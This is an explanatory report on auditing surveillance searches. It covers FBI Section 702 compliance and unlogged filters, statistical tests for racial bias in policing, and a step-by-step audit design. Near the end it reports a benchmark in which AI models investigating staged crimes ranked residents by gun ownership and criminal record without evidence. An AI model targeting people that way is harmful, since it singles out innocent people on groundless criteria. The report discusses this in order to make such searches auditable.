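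Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Staff ran one batch search for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests and another for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They also searched for members of Congress and for suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The software found what staff asked it to find, but staff lacked specific facts suggesting that the searches would turn up foreign intelligence or, as the rules then allowed, evidence of a crime.

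Some staff didn't know they were searching Section 702 data, because the FBI's systems included it unless users opted out. The designers chose this default to reduce the risk of missing a threat.

| When | What the FBI changed |
|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | Its systems leave out Section 702 data unless staff choose to include it |
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve any batch of 100 or more searches (any batch at all from September 2023) |
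| Autumn 2021 | Staff must explain in their own words which facts justify a search for an American |
| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians, political groups and journalists |
| June 2023 | Staff who repeatedly make negligent searches can lose access |

Congress wrote most of these changes into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. The Justice Department had 180 days to audit each search that the FBI labelled as about an American, though this duty was due to end by 20 April 2026. The act bans searches solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

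### What the 2025 review found

The act required the inspector general to check the results, and the review covers the first year under the new law. The National Security Division examined every search labelled as about an American and some labelled as about foreigners.

| What the division checked | Searches | Broke the rules | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search labelled as about an American | 9,089 | 127 (1.4%) | 49 lacked a lawyer's approval, 37 had typing errors |
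| A random sample of other searches across the FBI | 498 | 4 (0.8%) | 2 were in fact about Americans |
| Other searches at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | 10,667 | 149 (1.4%) | 64 were in fact about Americans, 43 were one person's searches for spam |

Of the 127 searches for Americans that broke the rules, 68 failed the standard itself. Typing errors accounted for 37 of these. A mistyped phone number breaks the standard because the FBI has no facts about whoever owns that number. In another 13, staff left out a limit, such as one restricting the search to a certain type of case. In the last 18, staff did not have enough facts, usually because the FBI could not connect the search term to someone it was investigating, or that person to a foreign power.

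Those 18 searches are the closest thing in the review to groundless targeting. They make up about one in 500 searches, which is a low rate, especially given that FBI staff had searched for 19,000 campaign donors a few years earlier.

However, the inspector general did not examine any individual searches and relied on the division's judgement of each one. The division has no direct access to the FBI's databases, so it works from weekly logs and asks staff for more information when it needs it. It is separate from the FBI and exposed many of the earlier violations, so its findings deserve some trust. But it also trains FBI staff and represents the government before the court. In 2018 the court found that the division and the FBI did not share a common understanding of the standard, so two careful readers can disagree about the same search. If the inspector general's own lawyers had judged even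 a few hundred of the 9,089 searches, outsiders would know whether the division's judgements are lenient.

A compliance rate also doesn't measure how useful the searches were. Only 38% of searches in 2024 returned any data, according to Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). A low yield can mean that agents had weak grounds for searching, but an agent may also have good reason to check whether an American was in contact with a target and find no contact.

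### Searches under the wrong label

A full audit of searches labelled as being for Americans misses any that are mislabelled. In its samples, the division found 66 searches for Americans that staff had marked as being about foreigners, or 0.6% of those it checked. One person who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of them. At that rate, if the FBI ran 100,000 searches marked as foreign in a year, the full audit would miss about 600 searches for Americans.

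Most of these mistakes were probably honest. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General also describes an employee who marked a search as foreign to see the results without writing a reason. The FBI considered more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six, including this one. The search met the standard, so the employee seems to have been avoiding the paperwork rather than hiding a bad search.

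The FBI also keeps no record of the requests it refuses. Its staff labelled 1,075 of the 9,089 searches as sensitive, and the division found none that failed the standard. Paul Abbate, the deputy director for most of that year, said he had refused several requests, either because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Without a record of refusals, nobody can check whether he and his successors apply the same test. The inspector general recommended keeping one. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough.

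### The filter that nobody counted

In August 2024 the division learned of a much bigger gap involving a filter in the FBI's main database. When an agent looked at a foreign target's communications, the filter listed everyone who had been in touch with the target. The agent could pick one of them and read that person's messages.

Suppose a target abroad has emailed 200 people, one of them a student in Ohio. If an agent types the student's email address into the search box, he needs a written reason and a lawyer's approval, and the division audits the search. If he picks the same address from the filter's list, he can read the same messages between the student and the target with no reason, approval or audit, because the FBI didn't count this as a search.

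The FBI's view is reasonable because the agent could already read all of the target's communications, and the filter only narrowed them down. For that reason, the division thought most uses of the filter, though not all, would have met the standard. But the filter still let an agent single out one American from everyone the target had written to, and the database didn't record who did this or why, so the division couldn't check its assumption.

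It concluded that using the filter counted as a search, told the court and had the FBI switch it off in early 2025. The FBI then rebuilt the filter so that it logs each use and prompts users for the usual reasons and approvals, and switched it back on later that year.

The division's audit of 9,089 searches included none of the earlier uses. If agents had used the filter to pick out Americans 1,000 times and lacked enough facts in a tenth of those cases, they would have made 100 groundless searches, compared with the 18 in the audit. The true number could be far lower or higher. *FISA Section 702* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, calls the total for 2024 "likely unknowable".

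On 17 March 2026 the court approved the programme for another year but objected to similar tools, according to New York Times reporting quoted in The American Prospect (2026). The ruling remains secret, so the details come from the press. The Brennan Center says the reports describe another FBI filter that avoided the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and similar tools at the CIA and the NSA. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also citing the Times, reports that the agencies can no longer use filters to examine the messages of particular people in contact with foreigners.

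If these reports are right, the department fixed one filter while others stayed in use, and the official figures for 2025 are also incomplete. The division also reviews all searches for Americans by CIA staff and every search term for an American that the NSA approves. But a review of logged searches can't catch searches the software never recorded.

The government has 180 days to review such rulings for release. It published the 2025 ruling after 178 days, going by the dates in the annual report of the ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The deadline for the 2026 ruling passed on 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), but the government had not published the ruling by early December. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses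 the government of breaking the law to hide misconduct. Congress is now debating the law while the public cannot read the court's latest findings on how agencies use it.

### Why the yearly totals are hard to compare

The official figures show an enormous fall in searches for Americans. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

| Reporting year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
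| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The peak in 2021 came mainly from batch searches in a single investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. Most of the fall in 2022 probably came from leaving out Section 702 data by default. That change ended many searches staff never meant to make, so it improved privacy without hindering the FBI much.

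The FBI also changed how it counts searches. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, also by supporters of a warrant requirement, notes that the bureau first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and around 200,000 for 2022. The lower figures in the table leave out repeat searches for the same term. Searching for one email address every week for a year counts as 52 searches under the old method and one under the new, so the 3.4 million and the 5,518 are not directly comparable. The division's audit did count repeats, which is one reason it covered 9,089 searches in a year that largely overlapped with the period for the 5,518.

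Uses of the filter are also missing from the total for 2024, from at least the start of 2025, and possibly from earlier years. The reported number of searches rose by 34% in 2025, although ODNI called the increase slight. Some of the rise may be because the rebuilt filter began to log searches that the FBI had previously ignored. Better records can raise an agency's totals, so an auditor who judged the FBI by its totals alone would penalise it for fixing the gap.

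### Did the reforms work?

The federal privacy board's staff concluded in April 2026 that the reforms were having their intended effect, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). They noted that the FBI's searches for Americans had fallen by about 87%, which matches the drop from 2023 to 2025. But the total can fall because FBI staff stop making bad searches or because they stop making good ones.

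The share of searches that failed the standard is stronger evidence. It fell from about 9.4% of those the division reviewed in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the new law. The division also found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches between 2019 and 2021, but only two since lawyers began approving every batch. Most of the improvement came before the 2024 law, so the default setting, the written reasons and the approval of batches probably did more than the law. The inspector general said one year was too short to show whether the progress would last.

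The reforms therefore seem to have worked for the searches that the FBI logs and labels correctly, if the division's judgements are sound, but they did not cover the filters.

### Would a warrant do better?

Just Security argues that internal checks cannot replace a judge, because the Fourth Amendment is meant to put a neutral person between the police and someone's private messages. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching for an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment from collecting a foreigner's messages. The trial court in that case later ruled the searches unconstitutional because the government had no warrant. In 2024 an amendment to require court orders for such searches failed in the House by a single vote.

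When the FBI made more than 200,000 searches a year, the government argued that requiring warrants would overwhelm the courts. That argument is much weaker now that the reported number has fallen to 7,413 in 2025. Most proposals would also let agents check whether an American had been in contact with a target and ask for a warrant only if so, which Just Security says would cut applications by 62% to 98%. At the 2025 rate, judges would receive about 150 to 2,800 applications a year, plus any for searches that the FBI has not been counting.

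A warrant requirement would also rule out some useful searches. Suppose foreign hackers discuss an attack on a hospital in Ohio, and the FBI wants to search for the hospital's email addresses to warn the staff. Nobody suspects the hospital of anything, so a judge might have no grounds for a warrant. The proposals include exceptions for security needs, and the FBI would have to use one of them or get the hospital's consent.

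A warrant rule would not have prevented most of the errors that auditors found. An agent with a warrant can still mistype a phone number, and he wouldn't ask for one to use a filter that his agency doesn't regard as a search. Of the 68 searches that failed the standard, a judge would most likely have stopped the 18 that lacked enough facts. The main advantage of a warrant is that someone outside the Justice Department would decide, which matters most if the department is too lenient with the FBI. But Congress would also have to define a search broadly enough to cover filters and require software to log every search.

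### Do audits deter searches that the FBI needs?

Some FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general that the checks had gone too far. They described "audit fatigue", in which staff avoid a justified search because of the forms, the lawyer's approval and the questions afterwards. They said some colleagues talked about "FISA jail", meaning the penalties for a search that breaks the rules. The National Security Division and the FBI's own auditors both reviewed every search for an American, and staff could get questions from both.

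The evidence that staff became reluctant to run searches is mostly second-hand. None of the interviewed staff who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though several had heard of others who were. Nobody has studied why the number of searches fell, and the report describes no threat that the FBI missed because someone avoided a search. One medium-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those about foreigners. Its lawyers have kept up with the work, and its agents like having a record that protects them if anyone questions a search later.

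But the worry that penalties deter agents from searching is plausible. The FBI introduced its penalties in June 2023, and its searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in that reporting year to 5,518 in the next. The 2024 law's approval rule can't explain most of that fall, because at the 2023 pace the FBI would have run more than 20,000 searches before the law passed. The penalties might explain some of it. They seem milder than rumoured, since simple typing mistakes rarely lead to a finding of negligence, but an agent who believes the rumours may still avoid the database.

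An auditor could test for missed searches the way the Justice Department tested the terrorist watchlist in 2009, when it looked for suspects agents had wrongly left off. Reviewers could sample open national security cases, identify the Americans whom agents had specific reasons to search for, and count how many they never searched for. If agents missed many, the FBI could make approval faster. It could also end the double review, as the inspector general proposed, by having its own auditors focus on areas the National Security Division does not cover. Just Security argues that a warrant would remove the fear of discipline, because an agent with a weak case would only have the application refused.

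### The law since June 2026

A procedural vote to extend Section 702 failed in the Senate in early June 2026, when seven Republicans joined Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The law expired on 12 June. The programme could continue because the court had already approved another year of collection in March, and American companies still have to hand over the data. The court's approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

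The court approves the FBI's search rules each year, so they should still apply. The duty to audit every labelled search is less certain to continue because of its April 2026 end date. The inspector general had recommended that the division keep auditing all of these searches whether or not the law required it, and the FBI said it would continue to work with the division on this.

In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme. That figure is a strong argument for collecting the data, but it does not show how much the FBI's searches for Americans contribute, or whether those searches could still work if they required a warrant.

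Some members want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicted "a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress for a warrant requirement and a proper debate outside the defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702.

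## Can statistics tell justified targeting from biased targeting?

Justice Department lawyers could judge the FBI's searches for Americans one at a time, but nobody could do that for millions of licence plate searches. An auditor of a large system has to look for patterns across many decisions. One common pattern is that officers list or search one group more than another. Economists and statisticians have spent decades trying to work out when such a gap is justified, mostly using records of police stops.

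### What to compare a list with

Suppose 40 of the 100 people on a town's watchlist belong to an ethnic minority. The minority makes up 20% of the town's residents, 38% of the people the town's courts want arrested, and 45% of the people who walk past the cameras. Its share of the watchlist is therefore twice its share of residents, about the same as its share of wanted people, and slightly below its share of passers-by.

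Researchers call this the *denominator problem*. The comparison with residents measures how heavily the list affects the group. The comparison with wanted people tests whether officers chose evenly among those who met the listing standard, but heavier policing of one neighbourhood can skew both the pool of wanted people and the list. Gang lists are even harder to judge because nobody has an independent count of gang members.

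*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) reviews some substitutes that researchers have found for studying traffic stops. One team estimated who was on the road from the drivers who were not at fault in two-car crashes. Others used stops that began with a speed camera or a police aircraft, which give officers less chance to pick drivers by race. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024), a study of New York, argues for using mobility data, which track where people go and not just where they live.

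Auditors also try to compare people who are similar in relevant ways, such as age and number of arrests. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) warn in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that an auditor can adjust for too many factors as well as too few. Suppose detectives list more Black teenagers as gang members because they treat public housing as gang territory. An auditor who compared only teenagers from the same housing might find no racial gap, even though living there is not evidence of gang membership.

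### Comparing hit rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that avoids the denominator problem by looking only at results. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard. The same *outcome test* applies to police searches. If searches of Black drivers find drugs less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

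A hit rate is an average over everyone officers search, while bias concerns the lowest level of suspicion at which they will search someone. Suppose officers search any driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs, whatever the driver's group. Suspicious drivers have a 30% chance in group A and a 12% chance in group B, and everyone else in both groups has a 1% chance. The hit rates will be 30% and 12%, which looks like bias against group B even though the officers applied the same rule to everyone.

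The test can also miss real bias. Suppose officers search drivers in group A only if they have at least a 20% chance of carrying drugs, but search drivers in group B at 5% or more. If everyone they search in group A has exactly a 20% chance, the hit rate is 20%. If half the people they search in group B have a 5% chance and half have a 35% chance, the hit rate is also 20%. An auditor comparing hit rates would see no difference, although officers searched some people in group B on evidence they would have ignored in group A.

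Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy point out in *On Outcome Tests of Bias* that a valid test needs results for the borderline cases. Police records do not mark which cases those are.

Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the simple outcome test in 2001. In their economic model, drivers know how likely police are to search them. If officers search one group more, its members carry drugs less, until searches of every group are equally worthwhile. At that point the hit rate equals the threshold and the test works. Critics replied that few drivers know their chance of a search that precisely. Their defence is weaker still for secret lists, since people can hardly adjust their behaviour to a list they don't know about.

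### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues developed the *threshold test*, which tries to estimate how much evidence officers require for each group. It works in four steps:

1. Assume that stopped drivers vary in how likely they seem to be carrying contraband. For each group in each police department, a curve describes the average chance and how widely drivers spread around it.
2. Assume that officers search every driver whose chance is above a threshold, which can differ by group and department.
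3. Calculate the search rate and hit rate that a given curve and threshold would produce.
4. Find the curves and thresholds that best fit the real rates in all departments at once.

Each group in each department has three unknowns (the average, the spread and the threshold), but there are only two known facts about it (its search rate and hit rate). With 100 departments and four groups, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 facts. Simoiu and colleagues built each curve from a part that depends on the driver's group and a part that depends on the department, which cuts the unknowns to 606. This assumes that groups differ from each other in much the same way in every department.

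They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Share of stopped drivers searched | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

An auditor looking only at hit rates would suspect bias against Asian drivers, but the estimated threshold for searching them is close to that for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%). Under the outcome test, this is evidence of bias against white drivers. But the estimated threshold was 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, so if the threshold test is right, the bias was against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that officers more often saw contraband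 in plain view in Black drivers' cars, and that these easy finds raised the hit rate.

The gap between white and Black or Hispanic drivers survived several checks, including leaving out searches that need less evidence, such as frisks for an officer's safety. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week, they found little difference, as expected. However, the records did not include the offence that officers suspected. If police accept weaker evidence when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often in Black drivers, the test could indicate bias where there is none. The reason they suspect it more often would still need explaining.

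With more detailed records, researchers can estimate the chance of success for each stop. Goel, Rao and Shroff did this in 2016 with New York's stop-and-frisk records, using what officers wrote about the place, the time and their reasons. In more than 40% of stops for suspected weapon possession, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1%. Black and Hispanic people were disproportionately subject to these low-probability stops, partly because officers stopped anyone on less evidence in high-crime areas, especially public housing, and partly because they stopped minorities on less evidence than white people in similar circumstances.

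This analysis comes closer to a target audit than any hit rate does, because it examines the grounds for each decision. It also suggested that police could have recovered most of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops most likely to find one. But the estimates rely on officers' own accounts of why they stopped someone.

### Stops after dark

The *veil-of-darkness test*, which Grogger and Ridgeway introduced in 2006, examines the decision to stop a driver. At 7 p.m. it is dark in winter and light in summer. If officers pick drivers partly by race, Black drivers should make up a smaller share of 7 p.m. stops when it is dark, because officers can't see a driver's race as well. Comparing stops at the same time of day helps separate the effect of light from changes in who is on the road.

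In a 2020 study, researchers, most of them at Stanford, used this and the other tests on about 95 million US traffic stops. In Texas, about 25% of the drivers police stopped just before sunset were Black, compared with about 20% of those stopped just after dusk, according to NYU's *Black Drivers More Likely to Be Stopped by Police*. Across all the data, the Black share of stops fell by about 5 to 10% after dark.

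Fewer police forces had good enough records of searches. In six cities, searches of white drivers found contraband 18.2% of the time, compared with 13.9% for Black drivers and 11.0% for Hispanic drivers. The estimated search thresholds were 10.0%, 5.0% and 4.6%, respectively. The gap was proportionally smaller, but still clear, among eight state patrol agencies.

The study also found that after Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana, officers searched about a third fewer drivers who turned out to have no contraband. Black and Hispanic drivers were still more likely to be searched than white drivers. Changing what police look for can therefore spare many innocent people from being searched without removing the gap between groups.

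Comparing daytime and nighttime stops can make bias look smaller than it is, because street lamps let officers see drivers at night. Broken tail lights are also easier to spot in the dark, so if Black drivers have more of them, police may stop Black drivers more at night for that reason, which would mask any bias in daytime stops.

### What the records leave out

Police usually record the people they stop but not those they see and ignore. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this omission can hide bias in what happens after the stop.

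Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians, and in each group 100 are fighting and 200 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone who is fighting, but stop jaywalkers only if they are Black. They use force against 40% of the Black people and 20% of the white people they stop for fighting, and against 5% of the jaywalkers they stop. They therefore use force on two and a half times as many Black people as white people (50 versus 20), although both groups behaved the same way. But the records cover only the people who were stopped, 300 Black and 100 white, so the rate of force is 17% for Black people and 20% for white people. An analyst comparing those rates would conclude that officers were slightly gentler with Black people.

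Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York's stop records from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in stops implied that police had handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race. Correcting for that bias raised the estimate to about 56,000, and raised the estimated share of force against these groups that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%. These estimates rely on an assumption about how many stops officers made because of race, which the researchers took from earlier studies of New York, including the one of weapon searches. They later published a *Corrigendum* about that assumption in one of their tables.

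Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, offer a simpler correction. An analyst multiplies the ratio of the groups' recorded rates of force by a "bias factor", which measures how over-represented the minority is among stops compared with all encounters. In the example, the recorded ratio is 17% to 20%, or about 0.83. Officers stopped three Black people for every white person but saw equal numbers of each, so the bias factor is 3. Multiplying the two gives the true ratio, 2.5. With real police data, though, someone has to estimate whom officers saw, so the denominator problem remains.

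Researchers disagree about how much the missing encounters matter. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that some decisions can be studied separately from earlier ones. For example, a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone reads a written report of the arrest. Even if the arrest was biased, a researcher with the same reports can compare similar files and test whether the prosecutor treated them alike.

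Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), replied that this rarely works for force during a stop. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and records seldom show how suspicious or angry the officer was. The method would then give the right answer only if two separate errors cancelled exactly.

The error can also exaggerate bias. Suppose a calm officer stops equal numbers of Black and white people and uses force on 10% of each group. A rough officer stops five Black people for every white person and uses force on half of each group. Neither officer treats Black and white people differently after stopping them, but the records will show more force per stop against Black people because the rough officer makes a larger share of their stops. Unless the auditor separated the officers, the figures would exaggerate bias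 in the use of force and would not show bias in the rough officer's stops.

This dispute affects how an auditor reads a surveillance system's records. A superintendent who approves a watchlist from written files is in much the same position as the prosecutor, so an auditor with those files could test whether the approvals were even-handed, but not whether officers had put forward the right people. A detective who thinks of a name and types it into a database is more like the officer on the street.

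### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Three recent methods try to make the older tests more reliable. One, from Gaebler and Goel's *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2025), combines the outcome test with the simpler *benchmark test*, which compares how often officers search each group. Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two tests must be right if one group's risks are consistently higher than the other's across the whole range.

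Suppose officers search members of group B on weaker evidence than they require for group A. If group B is riskier, officers will search it more often, which the benchmark test detects. If group B is less risky, searches of its members will find less, which the outcome test detects. A conclusion is therefore safe when both tests agree. When they disagree, the result is inconclusive, and disagreement is more common when the groups' underlying risks are very different. In a study of 2.8 million police stops in California, Gaebler and Goel found widespread discrimination.

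*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) combines the threshold test with the veil of darkness. Earlier threshold estimates, made separately for day and night, implied that the same people carried contraband at sharply different rates before sunset and after dusk. Yuan and Ye instead assume that people's risk of carrying contraband stays the same around twilight and that officers' thresholds fall or stay level in the dark. In simulated data, their method found more of the biased precincts than the standard test did and raised no false alarms, but it estimated the thresholds less accurately.

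Using New York stops from 2008 to 2012, they found, as earlier work broadly had, that police favoured white people, and they also found some additional disparities. Bias fell at night in some brightly lit precincts, where darkness can't have hidden much, so a change in police practice is a likelier explanation. Their claim that lower thresholds at night must also be more equal is weak. If officers apply a 10% threshold to both groups by day, but 9% to one and 5% to the other at night, both thresholds have fallen and are no longer equal.

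Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, test how easily conclusions about police use of force in New York could change. They first allow for bias in whom officers stop, as Knox and colleagues did, and find a substantial racial disparity in force. Then they allow officers in the same area and shift to differ in how often they meet minority civilians. If officers who use force readily also tend to walk the blocks where more minority residents live, force will fall more on those residents even if no officer treats anyone differently by race. Modest differences of this kind would undo the conclusion that officers discriminate. Census figures suggest such differences are possible in most patrol areas, but the study does not establish that they exist.

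Leavitt and colleagues separate how an officer treats people from the choice of where he patrols. But the result for residents may be the same either way, and an audit of coverage would count both.

### What would count as a hit for a list or a query

All of these methods use records of stops, where a search has a clear result, such as whether the officer found a knife. Lists and queries seldom have one.

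| Decision | Possible hit | Who would record it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing someone whom the courts want | An arrest | The arresting officer | The warrant leads to the arrest, however weak the original case |
| Listing someone to check bail or court conditions | A breach | The officer who makes the stop | Officers may check some people more thoroughly |
| Putting a suspect on the terrorist watchlist | Evidence of a plot | The FBI or an intelligence agency | Plots are so rare that the rate is near zero for every group |
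| Searching for a number plate | A sighting that helps the case | The detective who searched | The detective is judging his own search |
| Searching foreign intelligence for an American | Information that the FBI uses | The analyst who searched | A search can return messages that are no use to anyone |

The outcome test works best for people listed because of bail or court conditions, since whether they have breached a condition is a separate fact from why they were listed. The hit rate was 10% for the registered sex offenders whom officers stopped at the Notting Hill Carnival. An auditor could compare such rates by ethnicity, given enough cases. If the true rates were 20% for one group and 15% for another, the auditor would need about 900 checks of each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap. A small police force might need years to collect that many.

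Arrests are a poorer measure of whether targeting was justified when the people targeted already have warrants. If police arrest nearly everyone they correctly match, the hit rate will be close to 100% for every group, even if officers needed far less evidence to seek warrants against one group. The share of FBI searches that return data is also a poor measure, because a search made without good grounds can still return data.

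A low hit rate is also easy to misread. Suppose officers arrest 60% of the White people whom facial recognition correctly matches and 40% of the Black people. The gap could arise because detectives put Black people on the list for weaker reasons, leaving officers less to arrest them for, but an analyst might mistake it for leniency toward Black people.

### The records that an agency would need

The threshold test uses the share of people searched as well as the hit rate, so an auditor applying it to listings needs to know whom officers considered but did not list. Agencies rarely keep that information, and the FBI does not log the requests it refuses. For plate searches, the people officers did not look up include every other driver the cameras recorded, and it makes little sense to assume an officer considered them all. An agency could define a narrower pool, such as everyone named in a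 burglary file, and record which of them its detectives looked up.

The auditor would also need to know when each decision was made, which officer made it, what evidence was available beforehand, what the officer hoped to find, and what happened. The officer's identity matters because an average can hide a few officers who search badly. *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches* (Shea, 2023) assesses 50 officers individually. The same approach could identify a detective whose searches for members of one group rarely help an investigation.

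The auditor also needs to know the race or ethnicity of the people officers searched for. Flock's logs don't include it. Recording it for every search would create another sensitive database, but an auditor could draw a sample of searches and match the plates to driving licence records. The Stanford researchers similarly suggested checking the race that officers record at traffic stops against licence photographs.

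The veil-of-darkness test could work for license plate checks that officers run from a patrol car. The log records the time of each check, so an auditor could compare the registered owners of plates checked in daylight with those of plates checked after dark. The test can't work when a detective starts with a name. For watchlists, an agency could use the same idea by having a second officer judge a sample of files without names, photographs or addresses. Gaebler and colleagues describe a field trial in which researchers masked race in the police reports that prosecutors used for charging decisions.

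Even perfect records of this kind would fail to identify searches that succeed but should never have happened. The Tooele County detective who looked up his girlfriend's estranged husband found the man's car, so his search would count as a hit. A detective who looks for a fleeing gunman and finds nothing lowers the hit rate, so an auditor who ranked the two searches by results would rate the stalking above the search for the gunman.

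## How would an audit of lists and searches work, step by step?

A successful search can still be an abuse, so auditors need to examine the grounds the officer had before searching. Police inspectors, hospital privacy offices and cryptographers have each developed part of a method for this.

Suppose that 1,000 police staff in a city run a million searches a year of number plate records, custody photographs, social media posts and body-camera footage. The force also has a watchlist of 10,000 people. An audit could have six steps:

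1. List every way to search, including filters, alerts and AI assistants.
2. Log the same facts about every search, with the reasons written before the results appear.
3. Check a random sample of searches and list entries against the case files.
4. Run targeted checks for misuse that a random sample would miss.
5. Compare coverage and outcomes between neighbourhoods and groups.
6. Publish the results, correct the errors, notify the people affected and audit again.

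### List every way to search

The Justice Department's reviewers missed an FBI filter for years because the bureau did not count it as a search. Auditors can avoid this by counting any action that picks out records about a person, vehicle or place as a search, whatever its label in the software. That covers typing a name, clicking on someone in a suspect's list of contacts, and opening a map of one car's movements. An alert on a number plate keeps searching for months after the officer sets it up, so auditors should treat it as a list entry and check that it has an end date.

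The auditors can then test whether the log is complete. They add an invented driver and car to the database and look them up through every screen, phone app and data link that staff or the supplier can use. If they search by 40 routes and find 37 entries in the log, three routes leave no record. They should repeat the test after each major software update, because an update can add a new route.

### What to log

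Take a detective who is looking for a van that a witness saw near a burgled warehouse.

| Field | Entry for the van | What an auditor could catch |
|---|---|---|
| User | The detective's own login | Staff who lend their logins to others |
| Purpose | Find the vehicle used in the burglary | Purposes that the rules forbid |
| Evidence | A witness saw a white van leave at 2.10 a.m. | Searches based on no specific facts |
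| Case link | The burglary file, opened the day before | Closed or unrelated cases |
| Scope | White vans, six cameras, 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. | Nationwide searches for a local crime |
| Result | 11 vans | Searches that sweep in many bystanders |
| Action | Looked up two owners and visited one | Visits or stops without good grounds |
| Approver | None needed for a search this narrow | Supervisors who approve everything |

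The detective should fill in the purpose, evidence and case link before the software shows any vans. Otherwise she could write a reason to fit what she found. In an emergency, such as a missing child, officers could search first and explain within a day.

If typing a reason took 20 seconds, a million searches would require about 5,600 hours of typing, roughly a year's work for three full-time staff. Software can reduce this by recording the user, scope and result automatically and offering the detective a list of her open cases, so that she would only have to type the evidence.

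The log also has to be hard to alter. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone rewrites entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Whoever controls the whole log could still recalculate every later fingerprint, so the force should send the latest one to an outside body each day.

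### When an AI assistant does the searching

In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) describe a system for searching body-camera footage that they tested with the police in Rochester, New York. An AI model first describes each 30-second segment of footage and labels it "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". When an officer asks a question in ordinary language, an AI agent works out what to look up, searches the descriptions, re-examines the most likely clips and answers with links to them. It can re-examine at most six clips per question but can run any number of searches to find them.

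OmniEye logs the question, the clips the agent re-examined and fingerprints of its answer in a hash chain. A target audit would also need the officer's name and reason for asking, the model version and every search the agent ran. It would need the full text of the answer too, because a fingerprint can only confirm text that someone has kept.

The searches matter because an assistant can go wrong long before it answers. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) simulated the daily lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, along with the phone, bank, court and number plate records they would leave behind. They then had 16 AI models investigate staged incidents. In five tasks, the models had to identify who was responsible for a crime such as a shooting or an abduction, and no model succeeded in any of them. In the school shooting task, 12 models gave wrong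 answers and four declined to answer.

The researchers kept the models' queries and scripts, so they could see some of the causes. In one task, a model looked only at phones that had contacted the network during the gunfire, which ruled out the culprit's phone because it had disconnected a minute earlier. Some models also ranked the remaining people by gun ownership and criminal record, without evidence connecting them to the crime. An auditor would need the log of queries to see that this targeting was groundless, because the final answer alone would show a plausible suspect with a gun and a record.

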